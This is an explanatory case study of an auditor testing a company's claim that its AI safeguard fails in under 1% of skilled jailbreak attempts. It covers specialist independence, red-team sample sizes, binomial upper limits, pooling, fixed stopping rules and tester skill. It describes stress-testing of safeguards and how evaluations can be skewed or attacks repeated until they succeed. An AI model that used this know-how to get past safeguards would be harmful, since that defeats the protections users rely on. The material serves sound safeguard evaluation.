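The auditor doesn't have to decide which row is right, because even the most favorable row gives a figure nearly five times the 1% that the head of safeguards signed off on. The safeguard may still be excellent, since one that failed once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly have shown no failures in this test either. To find out, the auditor needs more test attempts and someone who can judge whether the testers were skilled.

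### The specialist who owns shares

The best available specialist, Pell, has spent three years attacking safeguards of this kind. He discloses on the objectivity questionnaire that he holds $300,000 of Tarnbrook shares from an earlier job there.

Under paragraph .11 of the PCAOB's AS 1210, the auditor can either do additional work to check what Pell does or engage someone else.

Having Pell do additional work would be quicker, since he could start tomorrow. But he could run hundreds of attempts, grade them all honestly, and leave out the one approach he thought most likely to succeed. A generalist reading the records wouldn't notice the omission. The auditor would need another specialist to check Pell's work, and that person might as well run the test instead.

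The auditor therefore engages Brandt. She has no ties to Tarnbrook, but she has tested fewer safeguards of this kind than Pell and can't start for a week. To partly make up for her having less experience, the auditor asks Pell for a list of approaches worth trying. He has a reason to leave some out, but any he includes can only make the test harder for Tarnbrook. Brandt writes her own list before she sees his, then adds two of his ideas.

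### The further attempts

Brandt and the auditor agree on 240 further attempts, which would bring the total to 300. If all the new attempts are clean, the upper limit would be just under 1%. They fix the number in advance because the simple formula doesn't hold if someone can stop or extend a test after seeing results. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) sets out this condition.

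They also use the same mathematics to work out how likely the safeguard is to pass, which *Available Guardrails* (2026) recommends for planning. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the rate Tarnbrook claims, the chance of 240 clean attempts is only about 30% (0.995²⁴⁰). The auditor tells the board this before the test starts, so that nobody treats a single failure as proof that the head of safeguards was wrong.

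Twelve testers make 20 attempts each, starting afresh every time and working for up to two hours. Brandt and a colleague read all 240 results themselves. They also read the 60 old results and find nothing that the grader missed. They find three failures among the new attempts.

That makes 3 failures in 300 attempts, an observed rate of 1.0%. With some failures in the sample, the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer failures would still have a 5% chance:

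Σ (i = 0 to 3) C(300, i) pⁱ (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(300, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 300 attempts fail. The solution is about 2.6%, and the auditor can find the same figure in the printed table.

The pooled rate of 2.6% is right only if the attempts in the two tests are comparable and the grading is sound. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing and measure it validly. These conditions are also sensible for pooling results. Both groups of testers attacked the same version under the same time limit, and Brandt applied one definition of failure to all 300 results. But she thinks the original six testers tried a narrower range of approaches than the other group.

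The original 60 attempts also reached the auditor because none of them had succeeded. If one had, Tarnbrook would probably have fixed the safeguard and tested again before anyone signed. The 240 new attempts don't have this problem, and on their own they give an upper limit of about 3.2%. *Bounded Loops* (2026) handles a similar case by treating the separate figures as the main result and the pooled one as a convenience. The auditor records both.

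**Whether to keep testing.** The observed failure rate of 1.0% isn't under 1%, but it doesn't disprove the claim, because a safeguard with a true rate of 0.5% would fail at least three times in 300 attempts about 19% of the time. The evidence is still insufficient, so the auditor considers a longer test.

After three failures, the upper limit would fall below 1% only if the test reached 773 attempts in total without a fourth. A safeguard that fails 0.5% of the time would have only about a 9% chance of getting through the remaining 473 attempts without failing. Extending the test because the result was disappointing would also break the rule that the number of attempts must be fixed in advance, and the release date is near. The auditor decides to report what the existing evidence supports.

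Tarnbrook then patches the weaknesses behind the three failures and proposes to report no failures in 300 attempts. Brandt confirms that the three successful attempts no longer work, but the auditor refuses the change because the patched safeguard is a new version and the other 297 attempts tested the old one.

### Whether the testers were good enough

The PCAOB expects a sample to be representative, with every item having a chance of selection. An auditor can draw invoices at random from a ledger, but nobody has a list of all possible attacks to draw from. Real attackers will choose whatever works. Kaur shows that a clean test sets no limit on the failure rate in actual use unless there is reason to think the test resembles that use. An attack that none of the testers tried might work every time, and could spread quickly once someone found it.

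Attackers can also keep trying. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At a 2.6% failure rate, the chance is 93%. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore describes estimating how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard, and says that the number of attackers and the range of their methods are both likely to grow after release. Brandt's testers succeeded three times in about 480 hours, or roughly once every 160 hours. The board may find that hourly figure easier to use than a percentage.

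Brandt has her testers attack an older safeguard to find out whether they could recognize a weakness. Outsiders had defeated that safeguard by a method Tarnbrook never published. Nine of the twelve testers defeat it. This is good evidence that a clean result from them would have been informative, though it doesn't show that they would find a weakness that takes months to discover.

Two of the three failures came from the same tester, who succeeded in 2 of her 20 attempts. A skilled attacker might therefore succeed far more often than the average tester. But if the three failures had fallen at random among the 240 attempts, two or more would have landed on one tester about 23% of the time. The auditor asks Brandt whether this tester did anything unusual. Brandt says the tester was more patient than the others but used no approach they had not tried.

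Brandt concludes that her testers are a fair stand-in for the attacker the head of safeguards described, but not for an organized team. The auditor can't verify this judgment by calculation and so records it in the file as Brandt's, with her reasons.

### The file note and the finding

The auditor attaches Brandt's memo unedited and writes this note:

Tarnbrook's head of safeguards signed a statement that the safeguard fails in under 1% of expert attempts. By "expert" she means a skilled person working alone for up to two hours without inside knowledge. Her evidence was 60 attempts by six testers, with no recorded failures. The log matches the testers' invoices, which show no other batch. Sixty attempts without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 4.9% on the failure rate, or 6.1% if the grader catches 80% of failures, so the evidence was not sufficient for the claim. The auditor first considered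 Pell as the specialist, but he disclosed $300,000 of Tarnbrook shares and nobody on the audit team could check his methods. Applying AS 1210.11, the auditor engaged Brandt instead, and Pell supplied only a list of approaches. Brandt and Tarnbrook both reported no ties. Brandt's team made 240 further attempts, a number fixed in advance, and read all 300 results. They found three failures, all in the new attempts. The upper limit is 2.6% for the 300 together and 3.2% for the 240 alone. Both figures assume independent attempts and sound grading, though two of the failures came from one tester. Brandt considers the testers comparable to the attacker defined above, but not to a team working for months, and the auditor relied on her judgment for this. Tarnbrook has since patched the safeguard, and the three successful attempts no longer work, but nobody has tested the new version further.

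For the finding, the auditor rejects "the safeguard is effective", because the test had no standard for effectiveness. "The safeguard failed" is no better, because the true rate may well be under 1%. The board receives this:

> Tarnbrook's evidence does not support the statement that the safeguard fails in under 1% of expert attempts. Skilled people working alone for up to two hours made 300 attempts and defeated it three times, a rate of 1.0%. If those attempts were independent and comparable, the failure rate for attempts of that kind is at most about 2.6%, at 95% confidence. The 240 attempts made for this audit give an upper limit of about 3.2% on their own. The auditor has not concluded that the true rate is above 1%. This finding applies to the version tested, not to the patched version Tarnbrook now plans to release. It does not cover attackers who work in teams or for longer, or methods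 the testers did not try.
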